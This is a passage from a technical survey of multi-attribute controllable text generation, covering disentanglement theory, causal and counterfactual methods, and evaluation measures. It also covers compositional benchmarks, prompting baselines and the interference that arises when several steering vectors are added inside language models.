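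Demirel and colleagues show a weaker result that doesn't assume additive energies but needs at least the same five combinations. If the data contain a reference combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute, one can identify a separate comparison for each attribute. One could then check whether a generated text looks more positive than negative, and more like business than sport, by the standards of the reference texts, but not whether it resembles real positive business news.

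### What labels buy

A representation is disentangled if each of its parts changes with only one property of the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

Two independent standard Gaussian variables show why. Let z₁ be sentiment and z₂ be topic, and define

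u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first converts u back to z produces the same texts with the same probabilities. But changing u₁ alone changes both sentiment and topic. A method can't identify the right pair of variables from the texts alone. The theorem extends this to any distribution with independent variables and shows that there are infinitely many such scrambled versions.

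The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

Correlation between attributes makes the problem worse. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) considers models that treat the latent variables as independent. If such a model kept sentiment and topic separate, it would generate cheerful war reports more often than they occur in the data. It can match the data exactly only if it mixes sentiment and topic in its latent variables. Training it to maximise the likelihood of ordinary news therefore discourages the separation that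 a user needs to request an unusual combination.

MAGIC doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it has labels for both attributes of each news article. The labels identify which change in the vector should count as a change of sentiment, and they also show which articles already have the rare combination. However, the ablations suggest that using labels only to train classifiers isn't enough. A classifier can find the topic in a vector that also contains sentiment, so the swaps have to remove the sentiment.

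Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels were enough to realign entangled variables after training. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that imprecise and incomplete labels also work surprisingly well, especially when they are used during training. Both results come from image data with clearly defined properties such as size and orientation. The sentiment of a news article is less clearly defined, and many articles are neutral. When Liu and colleagues measured the sentiment of AGNews with a classifier trained on reviews, they had to soften its scores considerably to keep neutral articles near 0.5.

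### Control as a causal intervention

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, treat unwanted correlations as a problem of cause and effect. A hidden variable z, called a confounder, influences both the attribute a and the text x. An ordinary conditional model learns

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) · p(z | a)

Hu and Li replace it with the distribution that would result from setting the attribute by intervention, which they write as do(a):

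p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) · p(z)

The difference is in the last factor. Suppose that half of all reviews are about restaurants, and that 90% of restaurant reviews are positive but only 10% of the others are. A model conditioned on positive sentiment generates restaurant reviews 90% of the time. Under the intervention, the share is 50%, as in the data overall.

To rewrite an existing text, Hu and Li's model infers z from the text, sets the attribute to its new value and decodes again. MAGIC's swap similarly keeps the topic part and replaces the sentiment. Hu and Li add an explicit requirement that the model infer the same z from the rewritten text as from the original.

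They tested the approach on Yelp data with about this degree of correlation. Fewer than 2% of the reviews had a category label, and only about 1,000 of those broke the usual pairing of sentiment and category. The causal model produced the requested sentiment 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the conditional model. A classifier's guess of the category matched the requested sentiment in 59.8% of the causal model's texts and 78.7% of the conditional model's, where 50% would mean no correlation. Without the training objectives that concern z and the category, the causal model was still more accurate than the conditional model, at 91.1%, but the match rose to 89.2%, so better control of one attribute can accompany a stronger correlation with another.

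The intervention is most useful when someone requests only one attribute and wants the others to vary naturally. A request for positive business news already fixes both sentiment and topic, so there is no average over topics to correct. The model must still learn p(x | positive, business), which is hard with few examples. The causal formula also depends on this distribution, because it includes every pairing of a and z, but it doesn't supply the missing texts.

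### Counterfactuals in larger language models

With instruction-following models, researchers can ask a stronger model to write training examples. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write about 10,000 examples for each task in a benchmark, including one that combines sentiment and topic. They trained several small sets of add-on weights, with a learned mixture for each aspect, and kept the gap loss from intersection search. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy on the combined task from 62.4% to 77.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 75.6%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training examples. They didn't compare their method with MAGIC, which continues a given opening and can't follow instructions.

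In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work out what a particular text would have been if the model had been different. They describe sampling as adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the highest total. They infer noise that could have produced the original text, change the model and generate again with the same noise. A change aimed at one attribute can alter much of the text. When they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, the museum's founder in one text also became a pope and the founding date moved by two centuries.

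These counterfactuals depend on how random noise determines the output, which the model's probabilities don't specify. Suppose a model writes "good" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, and a change raises the probability of "good" to 0.6. If the new rule is "below 0.6", every "good" stays "good". If it is "above 0.4", only a fifth of them do. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to the Gumbel method partly for this reason and proposes a simpler one that keeps the model random.

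Keeping the noise behind individual tokens fixed also doesn't preserve the text's meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a case in which steering the gender of a biography also changed the person's profession. The paper's method carries over a chosen high-level property, such as the profession, instead of the token-level noise. This is closer to reversing one attribute and keeping the rest, but someone has to choose which properties to keep.

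Correlated attributes also affect steering vectors. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. When the sentences did contradict each other, the model's correct answers were nearly always "contradiction" and its errors "entailment", so a vector computed from the difference between correct and incorrect answers mostly captured a preference for one label. The paper lists counterfactual examples with swapped labels among the possible remedies.

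In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead break up a mixed vector after computing it. They pair similar activations from two sets of texts, take the differences and train a sparse autoencoder on them, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few recurring directions. A vector for "unsafe" behaviour contained directions related to refusal, and removing those changed the model's behaviour. They note that they use "disentangle" to mean finding consistent, interpretable directions, not in the theorem's strict sense.

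## What the reported success rates measure

The comparisons so far use two measures. The papers on intersection search, PriorControl and MAGIC report average relevance, the mean of separate scores for sentiment, topic and non-toxicity. Ding and colleagues evaluate MacLaSa by joint success, the share of texts that have both the requested sentiment and the requested topic. Joint success matters more to someone who asks for positive business news, because a negative report about profits is useless to them but its topic score still raises the average.

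### What an average says about joint success

The reasoning that gave a range for LatentOps's joint success works for any two attributes. If a share s of texts has the requested sentiment and a share t has the requested topic, the share that has both lies between

max(0, s + t − 1) and min(s, t)

In its original test, intersection search scored 86.7% on sentiment and 84.8% on topic, so between 71.5% and 84.8% of its texts succeeded on both. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 73.5%. It scored 90.7% on non-toxicity, and requiring that as well lowers the minimum to 62.2%.

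Average relevance can also be fairly high for a method that ignores the request. Such a method would match the requested sentiment half the time and the topic a quarter of the time, and with harmless openings, about 95% of its texts would be non-toxic. Its average relevance would be 57%, but only 12.5% of its texts would have both the right sentiment and the right topic. PPLM's average relevance of 71.0% is only about 14 points higher than that 57%.

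The size of an improvement also depends on whether it is reported as a relative increase or in percentage points. Liu and colleagues report that MAGIC improves on PriorControl by 7.4% on imbalanced data, which is the relative increase from 86.2 to 92.6, or 6.4 percentage points. MacLaSa's published improvement of 11.62% over the best baseline is also relative, and equals 6.2 points.

### One method in two tests

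Ding and colleagues measured joint success of 49.79% for intersection search, far below the range that its original scores imply. The results for each combination show where the difference arises:

| Combination | Joint success implied by the original scores | Joint success measured by Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, world | 38.5–58.0% | 37.4% |
| Positive, sports | 71.3–84.7% | 71.6% |
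| Positive, business | 79.3–87.6% | 72.8% |
| Positive, science and technology | 95.8–96.1% | 72.8% |
| Negative, world | 41.4–69.7% | 46.8% |
| Negative, sports | 58.6–78.6% | 35.9% |
| Negative, business | 96.6–96.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative, science and technology | 90.8–92.8% | 34.9% |

The ranges are correct only if the original scores are shares of texts, which is doubtful. Each combination had 175 texts, and no whole number out of 175 gives 99.9%, the sentiment score for negative business news. The scores may instead be averages of the classifier's confidence, or of several runs. If they are average confidence, a text that fails can still count for as much as 0.5 instead of 0, which widens the ranges. Even so, at least 93% of the negative business texts would have had both attributes, so the choice of measure can't explain a drop to 26.1%.

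Most of the gap comes from negative requests, which suggests that the sentiment classifier is the cause. The original test used one trained on Yelp reviews, while Ding and colleagues trained theirs on IMDb film reviews. Liu and colleagues also scored sentiment with a Yelp classifier, and in their balanced condition eight of nine methods did better on negative requests than on positive ones. In the test by Ding and colleagues, all eight methods did better on positive requests. MacLaSa's sentiment score under the Yelp classifier is 91.5% for negative requests and 78.5% for positive ones, but its joint success in its own paper's test is much higher for positive requests. News reports have little in common with either kind of review, so each classifier may have a default label for unfamiliar text, and the two defaults may differ.

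The texts also seem to have changed, so the classifier isn't the whole explanation. The output of intersection search had a perplexity of 28.4 under GPT-2 large in the original test and 12.5 in the later one. Ding and colleagues also used fewer openings and at least four times as many training sentences per attribute. The method is sensitive to K, and if they kept K at 200, each group of neighbours covered 1% of an attribute's texts, compared with 4% to 8% originally. They also don't report hand-tuning the weights for intersection search, and its original scores relied on that tuning.

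MacLaSa's result also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues retrained it and measured 85.0% on sentiment and 85.1% on topic. If those are shares of texts, at least 70% had both the requested sentiment and the requested topic, compared with 59.2% in MacLaSa's own test. MacLaSa's lead over intersection search almost disappears, at 88.2% average relevance against 87.4%. However, Liu and colleagues evidently copied the intersection search scores from the earlier paper, since they match the original scores for every combination. They were therefore comparing a retrained MacLaSa with a carefully tuned version of intersection search.

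### When classifiers and people disagree

Ding and colleagues trained their scoring classifiers on IMDb and AGNews, the datasets they also used to train the generators. If the generator learns to express "positive" with the vocabulary of film reviews, a classifier trained on film reviews is likely to label its text positive. A classifier trained on other data is less likely to do this but can misclassify unfamiliar text, as the switch between positive and negative suggests.

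Human raters ranked some methods differently than joint success did. Mix&Match had the third-highest joint success, at 50.2%, but raters gave it 1.21 out of 5 for having the right attributes, the lowest of all eight methods. Contrastive Prefix beat PPLM by 35 percentage points on joint success but by only 0.08 on the raters' scale. MacLaSa came first on both measures, so its lead is more believable than the ranking of the methods below it.

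Joint success also compounds the classifiers' errors, so a low joint score on four aspects can be partly due to those errors. On real restaurant reviews, Zhong and colleagues' classifiers were right 98.7% of the time for sentiment, 88.6% for tense, 78.0% for type of cuisine and 70.7% for the reviewer's gender. A generator that wrote reviews indistinguishable from real ones would average about 84% across the four aspects. If the classifiers' errors were independent, its measured joint success would be only 48%, even though every text had the right attributes.

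### Fluency and repetition

Researchers often use perplexity as a proxy for fluency, and sometimes it works well. When Zhong and colleagues compared ten methods, ranking them by perplexity gave almost the same order as ranking them by human ratings of fluency. Only intersection search and PriorControl swapped places, and their perplexities were nearly equal. Average perplexity ranged from 18 for GPT-3.5 to 328 for PPLM, whose output was barely readable.

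Lower perplexity does not always mean that raters find the text more fluent. In the original test of intersection search, GeDi had a perplexity of 116.6 and Contrastive Prefix had 31.9, but raters scored GeDi higher for fluency, at 3.08 against 2.26. In the test by Ding and colleagues, intersection search had by far the lowest perplexity, but raters scored MacLaSa higher for fluency, at 3.25 against 2.67.

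Repetition explains part of this, because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. The share of two-word sequences that are distinct, a measure of variety, was 0.28 for intersection search and 0.60 for MacLaSa. Some of intersection search's repetitive sentences about "bad" things also mention a sporting contest, so both the sentiment and topic classifiers can count them as successes. Success rates should therefore be reported with a measure of variety.

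Perplexities from different papers are also hard to compare. Measured with GPT-2 large, the perplexity of text from intersection search is 12.5 in one test, 28.4 in another and 123.7 in the review benchmark of Zhong and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues sampled each token from the 200 most probable ones, which allows more unusual words than a smaller set would.

### How much the raters agree

Human ratings are only a partial remedy, because the raters often disagree. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa:

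κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. κ was 0.36 in the original test of intersection search, 0.32 for Ding and colleagues and 0.38 for Liu and colleagues. If chance agreement were 30%, a κ of 0.32 would mean two raters gave the same score 52% of the time.

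This is less damaging than it sounds, partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Averages over many texts can also be fairly stable when single ratings are not, and Ding and colleagues had four people rate 800 texts per method. MacLaSa's lead of 0.87 in attribute relevance is probably real, but MAGIC's lead of 0.02 over PriorControl on balanced data, averaged over the three attributes, is too small to be meaningful.

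Zhong and colleagues obtained much higher agreement, with κ between 0.78 and 0.92. Their instructions tied the scale to the number of wrong attributes, with a 3 meaning at most one and a 2 at most two. This also makes the ratings closer to a measure of joint success. But the raters scored only ten texts per method for each dataset and condition, so even with close agreement, the sample may be too small to be representative.

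### Combinations missing from the training data

The shared test bed can't show whether a method creates new combinations, because nobody knows which ones its single-label training texts already contain. CompMCTG, the benchmark of Zhong and colleagues, uses reviews with a label for every aspect, so the researchers can remove chosen combinations from training. It has four datasets with between 8 and 40 combinations each, and three ways of splitting them:

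- **Hold-out** removes one combination at a time and averages the results over all of them.
- **Half split** trains on half of the combinations and tests on the other half. The split makes the pairs of attributes in the two halves as different as possible.
- **Few-shot** keeps the smallest number of combinations in which every attribute still appears. For the dataset with 40 combinations, this is five.

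For the half split, the difference between the halves is 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of attribute pair i in the two halves and α is between 0 and 1. The split is chosen by searching for a large difference. On one restaurant dataset, two of the methods performed almost as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones when the halves were random, but worse on unseen combinations when the halves were deliberately different.

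The table shows accuracy averaged over the aspects, first for combinations seen in training and then for unseen ones. CTRL here is GPT-2 fine-tuned with attribute codes in front of each text.

| Method | How it learns | Hold-out | Half split | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Prefix | All aspects jointly | 83.8 / 80.4 | 81.2 / 69.8 | 79.9 / 57.6 |
| CTRL | All aspects jointly | 78.9 / 75.1 | 77.8 / 70.0 | 77.9 / 65.9 |
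| Intersection search | Each aspect separately | 84.8 / 55.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 | 87.8 / 51.5 |
| PriorControl | Each aspect separately | 73.6 / 49.9 | 78.2 / 50.1 | 85.2 / 51.7 |
| FUDGE | Classifier during decoding | 59.4 / 42.1 | 57.2 / 41.5 | 58.0 / 40.9 |
| PPLM | Classifier during decoding | 41.1 / 40.6 | 42.3 / 39.6 | 43.1 / 40.2 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Five examples in the prompt | 62.6 / 40.8 | 63.0 / 42.1 | 62.8 / 43.0 |
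| GPT-3.5 | Five examples in the prompt | 56.6 / 49.2 | 57.1 / 49.8 | 56.6 / 49.5 |

Guessing would score about 41% on these datasets, and FUDGE and Llama 2 fall to that level on unseen attribute combinations. PPLM's accuracy drops the least, but only because it hardly controls the attributes to begin with. The two latent-space methods drop the most. The paper reports an average relative drop of 22.3% for intersection search, but its own accuracies imply about 38%.

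A method can score well above chance on average accuracy without ever producing all the requested attributes together. Suppose a method responds to each held-out combination by writing the most similar combination from its training data, with one attribute wrong. It would get one of two attributes right on two of the datasets, two of three on another and three of four on the last. With perfect classifiers, its average accuracy would be 60% and its joint success rate zero. Both latent-space methods have a lower average accuracy than this in the hold-out test.

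Contrastive Prefix produces unseen combinations. On Amazon reviews, which have two aspects, its average accuracy for held-out combinations is 87.6% according to the classifiers, which means that at least 75% of the texts had both attributes. The raters' scores fit this contrast, with relevance falling in the hold-out test from 4.19 to 4.01 for Contrastive Prefix and from 4.10 to 2.55 for intersection search.

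Zhong and colleagues also propose a remedy for the jointly trained methods, called Meta-MCTG. It simulates the problem during training:

1. Take a batch of texts, such as positive sports texts in the past tense and negative film texts in the present tense.
2. Calculate a trial update of the model from this batch.
3. Test the trial version on a second batch that recombines the same attributes, such as positive film texts in the past tense.
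4. Update the original model to reduce the loss on both batches, usually giving the second a weight of 0.01.

The second batch penalises updates that help only with the combinations in the first. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.9 points. The largest gain, 3.64 points for CTRL on the half split of Yelp, closed about a third of the gap between seen and unseen combinations. The method can't help in the few-shot test, which has too few combinations to build the second batch.

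### Requests in ordinary language

The jointly trained methods above learn a separate code or prefix for each attribute. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) instead writes each request as a sentence, such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic," and uses a grammar to produce many wordings of it. The paper uses two models. One is a fine-tuned GPT-2 small that continues from the request. The other is a version of FUDGE with a classifier that predicts whether the unfinished text fits the request.

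To create unseen combinations, the researchers removed the length labels from every text in one class, such as sports, and later asked for sports texts of a given length. Compared with training on the full data, joint success for the model that continued from the command fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 59.3% on news and from 54.7% to 53.7% on Yelp reviews. FUDGE's joint success fell from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews.

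The two models therefore ended up close together on news, and the smaller drop partly reflects a lower starting point. Length is also unusually easy to combine with a topic, since a sports report can be short or long without changing its subject. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With all the training data, FUDGE had the right sentiment in 77.5% of reviews and the right length in 97.2%, so at least 74.7% should have had both, but the reported figure is 64.0%. The separate and joint scores can't come from the same texts, though the discrepancy is much too small to explain a fall to 4.6%.

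An unseen attribute was much harder to produce than an unseen combination of attributes. When Zhang and colleagues removed a topic from training and asked for it by name, the command model produced it 22% of the time, and 45% of the time after extra training on other news datasets.

### Prompting as a rival method

Instruction-following models allow anyone to ask for several attributes directly. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and MAGIC, trained on imbalanced news, were almost level overall:

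| | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 92.6 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 83.5 | 96.6 | 18.7 |

MAGIC and GPT-3.5 tie on average relevance, but MAGIC probably leads on joint success. If the scores are shares of texts, the results for individual combinations imply that MAGIC's joint success on sentiment and topic is between 83.0% and 87.5%, and GPT-3.5's is between 80.8% and 83.0%.

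The test favoured MAGIC over GPT-3.5. Both MAGIC and the topic classifier were trained on AGNews, MAGIC on thousands of its articles. "World" is a section of that dataset with its own conventions, which GPT-3.5 had to infer from three examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues also searched for the best MAGIC weights for every combination of attributes, but gave GPT-3.5 one standard prompt. The general-purpose model still came very close, which was already a bad sign for specialised methods in 2024.

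The poor results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in CompMCTG are weak evidence about how well prompting works. Zhong and colleagues replaced the names of attributes with codes such as "cuisine-0", so the models had to infer from five examples what each code meant. This tests learning from examples, whereas a user would name the attribute in plain words, for instance by asking for a review of an Asian restaurant.

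In more recent tests, which request attributes in ordinary words, the difficulty depends on the pair of attributes. Labroo and colleagues asked for attributes at five levels of strength. When they requested assertiveness as well as formality in arguments, the correlation between requested and judged levels of formality barely changed for Gemma 3-12B, from 0.98 to 0.97. But in stories, the correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also specified politeness. These correlations measure one attribute at a time, so they are closer to average relevance than to joint success.

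Prompting also compares well with changing a model's internal activations. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested single targets ranging from broad, such as sounding enthusiastic, to very specific, such as doing so with the word "hooray". They scored each response from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the instruction and for fluency, and took the harmonic mean of the three scores. On Gemma 2-9B, prompting without examples averaged 3.10 and the best activation method 2.56. The two were about equal on broad targets, at 3.0, but on the most specific ones prompting scored 3.1 and the best activation method 1.9.

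Newer work applies latent-space search to the activations of larger models. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) represents attributes as distributions over sparse features and uses gradients to search among them, much as MacLaSa searches its own latent space. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains one classifier for several behaviours on a model's hidden activations and uses the classifier's gradient to steer the model.

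Judging by these tests, the older latent-space methods no longer have a clear advantage in accuracy. In the direct comparison, MAGIC nearly tied with GPT-3.5 on a test that suited MAGIC, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The remaining advantages are mainly in size and access. MAGIC works with a model as small as GPT-2 medium, and its weights let a user adjust the balance between attributes numerically.

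## Adding several steering vectors inside a language model

A language model already contains something like a latent space, because every layer represents each token as a vector of activations (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). Steering methods use this space instead of training an encoder to build one, and the model's remaining layers act as the decoder. The simplest way to steer toward several attributes is to add one steering vector per attribute to the activations.

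### From contrasting examples to a vector

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, compute a vector for conciseness from 540 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is an ordinary instruction, and the other adds a phrase such as "Be concise". They run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer, at the last token before the answer begins. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

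v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average for prompts with the added phrase and μ₀ the average for prompts without it. While the model generates text, a program replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. The later layers process the result like any other activation. The same calculation on 260 English sentences and 260 sentences in the target language gives a vector for output language.

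### What the angle between two vectors does

Let u and v be steering vectors of length 1 for two attributes, and suppose that the dot product of the activation with each vector determines how strongly the text shows that attribute. Adding αu + βv raises the first dot product by α + β(u·v) and the second by β + α(u·v). With u = (1, 0) and both strengths equal to 1, the result depends on the direction of v:

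| v | u·v | Sum u + v | Sum · u | Sum · v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Orthogonal vectors, which meet at a right angle, keep their full effects when added. Vectors that point in similar directions overshoot, and vectors that point in opposing directions weaken each other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports both cases in real vectors, with a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones and −0.45 between those for concise and expert tones. It also finds that the lengths of unscaled vectors vary widely. If the third v in the table were three times as long, the sum would be (−0.8, 2.4), and the first attribute would move the wrong way.

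One remedy is to subtract from v its component along u. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes this among four ways of combining vectors. The subtraction protects only the first attribute. In the third row, v becomes (0, 0.8) and the sum becomes (1, 0.8). The sum's dot product with u is 1, so the second vector no longer disturbs the first. Its dot product with the original v is only 0.04, because u still cancels most of the second vector's effect.

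Increasing the strengths also works. In the third row, setting both strengths to 2.5 gives the sum (1, 2), and both dot products are 1 again. The same is possible for any two vectors that aren't exactly opposite. The sum is longer here, at 2.24 units compared with 1.41 for orthogonal vectors.

### Output language and conciseness

Kang and colleagues tested whether plain addition works if each vector goes in at the layer that suits it. They first steered one attribute at a time, trying four layers and five strengths per model, and found that language responds best in early layers and conciseness in middle ones. At the latest layer they tried, language steering failed almost completely at every strength. They then used these settings to steer both attributes at once:

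| Model | Language: layer, strength | Conciseness: layer, strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, 4 | 14, 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16, 4 | 36, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10, 40 | 22, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12, 80 | 28, 80 |

The Qwen models need larger strengths because their activations differ by larger amounts. Each model answered 70 English questions for each of nine target languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language, the relative reduction in length, and a judge model's rating of relevance and coherence.

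Steering toward both attributes generally scored lower than asking the model for a short answer in the target language. Results varied a lot between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B did worst. Kang and colleagues list a German reply to a question about vaccination and herd immunity as a success, but it has grammatical errors and leaves out herd immunity. The paper's general conclusion that adding vectors works is based mainly on a different pair of attributes.

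Kang and colleagues suggest that the angle between the vectors explains the weaker result, but this is doubtful. The cosine between the language and conciseness vectors is slightly positive in late layers, especially for languages that need more tokens for the same content, but the vectors are added at early and middle layers, where it is close to zero. The steering strengths may matter more. Kang and colleagues chose them for each attribute alone and didn't tune them again for the pair, and several are the highest values they tried. The experiment therefore shows that good settings for single attributes aren't always good enough together, but not that the two vectors can't be combined.

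### When the traits are correlated

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied traits whose vectors are far from orthogonal. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The cosine between the vectors for seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems is 0.87.

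One can also set the activation's position along a steering vector instead of adding a fixed amount. This moves an activation less if it already shows the trait. But if two vectors u and v are correlated, setting the second trait partly undoes the first. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore write the part of the activation that lies in the plane of u and v as z₁u + z₂v, and set z₁ and z₂ separately. Changing one coefficient doesn't change the other, so they can be set in either order.

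Although the two coordinates are independent, their effects may not be, because raising z₁ by 1 moves the activation along u, which raises its dot product with v by u·v. Using coordinates also makes no difference if one adds to them instead of setting them, since adding α to z₁ and β to z₂ is the same as adding αu + βv to the activation.

To measure interference, Ogasawara and colleagues hold the strength of one trait fixed, vary the strength of the other from −2 to 2, and compute the standard deviation of the first trait's score. They then average over the first trait's strengths. The score is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. Lower values mean less interference:

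| Measured trait | Other trait | Cosine | Plain addition | Separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Coordination | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Wealth | Power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Wealth | Coordination | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Wealth | Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Wealth | Short-term reward | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

For the highly correlated pairs, the average falls from 1.51 to 0.83, but most of this gain seems to come from setting positions instead of adding vectors. Setting positions without the change of coordinates gives 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. The new coordinates spread the interference evenly between the traits but don't lower the average.

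The rows for wealth also show that the angle explains little of the interference, which falls by only about a quarter under plain addition as the cosine drops from 0.73 to 0.03. Nearly orthogonal vectors can still affect each other's traits, at least at these fairly large strengths.

Ogasawara and colleagues also calibrate each vector by limiting it to the range of strengths over which the trait's score rises steadily. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, adding the vectors without this limit lowered accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 63.0% to 43.5%. Adding them with the limit lowered it only to 54.0%. Setting positions raised it to 84.0%, or to 78.5% with the separate coordinates.

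### Interference in diffusion language models

Discrete diffusion language models start with masked or corrupted tokens and refine all positions together over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four of these models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features, each with its own direction, and picked the features that differed most between contrasting texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. They steered an attribute by shifting its features, so the total change to the activations is again a sum of vectors.

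Zhou and colleagues measure interference as the change in attributes that were not steering targets. Classifiers score the outputs for sentiment, topic and formality. For each non-target attribute, the researchers take the absolute change in the classifier's average confidence compared with unsteered text, then average these changes in percentage points. Using absolute values prevents a rise in one attribute from cancelling a fall in another.

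In one experiment they steered only sentiment, at a constant strength, and varied the number of features. With 50 features, positive sentiment on the SEDD model rose from 29.0% to 88.5%, but formality also rose, from 57.7% to 94.5%, and the sports topic fell from 20.3% to 17.5%. The interference is therefore (36.8 + 2.8)/2, or 19.8 points. The same calculation gives the second number in each cell below, and the first is the gain in positive sentiment:

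| Features | SEDD, 124M | MDLM, 124M | DREAM, 7B | LLaDA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 3.3 | 16.0 / 1.9 | 11.8 / 6.0 | 4.4 / 5.3 |
| 5 | 24.5 / 12.0 | 39.5 / 5.4 | 20.3 / 7.8 | 5.9 / 5.8 |
| 20 | 42.5 / 16.3 | 58.5 / 4.3 | 24.8 / 12.8 | 10.9 / 7.3 |
| 50 | 59.5 / 19.8 | 66.5 / 7.2 | 31.8 / 10.5 | 8.9 / 7.3 |

Using more features increased both the effect and the interference on SEDD. The pattern was less regular on MDLM and DREAM, and there was no gain on LLaDA beyond 20 features. Zhou and colleagues chose 20, explaining that lower-ranked features increasingly encode other attributes as well. The table is weak evidence for that explanation, because adding features at the same strength also steers the model harder. On SEDD, the interference per point of sentiment gained falls from 0.49 with five features to 0.33 with 50, although formality was by then close to its maximum.

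When two attributes shared no features, the cosine between their steering vectors was at most 0.15. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attributes may still interfere with each other, because later layers can mix them and because some attributes, such as positive sentiment and formality, are correlated in ordinary text.

The timing of steering matters as well as its direction. In MDLM, topic features reach half of their final growth after 2% of the denoising steps, and sentiment features after 23%. Steering each attribute mainly during the steps when it forms reduced the worst interference on MDLM from 57 to 33 points, but the benefit was smaller or absent on other models.

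Adjusting the relative strengths of steering vectors can make them work better together. When Zhou and colleagues steered MDLM towards positive and formal text with equal strengths at every step, average confidence was 32.3% for positive sentiment and 68.1% for formality. They then gave the more easily steered attribute less weight. Confidence rose to 78.4% for positive sentiment and fell only slightly, to 65.4%, for formality, but perplexity rose from 84.9 to 97.8.

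Classifiers can be highly confident that a text has the target attributes even when the text is unusable. When steered towards positive, informal text about sport, DREAM produced "a match in 3 final the all match good there time time". The classifiers rated the output 100% positive, 100% about sport and 77% informal.

### Steering only some tokens

Plain addition applies the same push to every token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, let the push depend on the token. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces an activation a with

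a + Σₜ Gₜ(a) θₜ

where θₜ is the vector for attribute t and Gₜ(a) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. In a question about how immigration has "harmed" the job market, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises gates that open on text that is already fine, gates that open too often, and vectors that are not orthogonal. Finally, the method rescales each activation to its original length.

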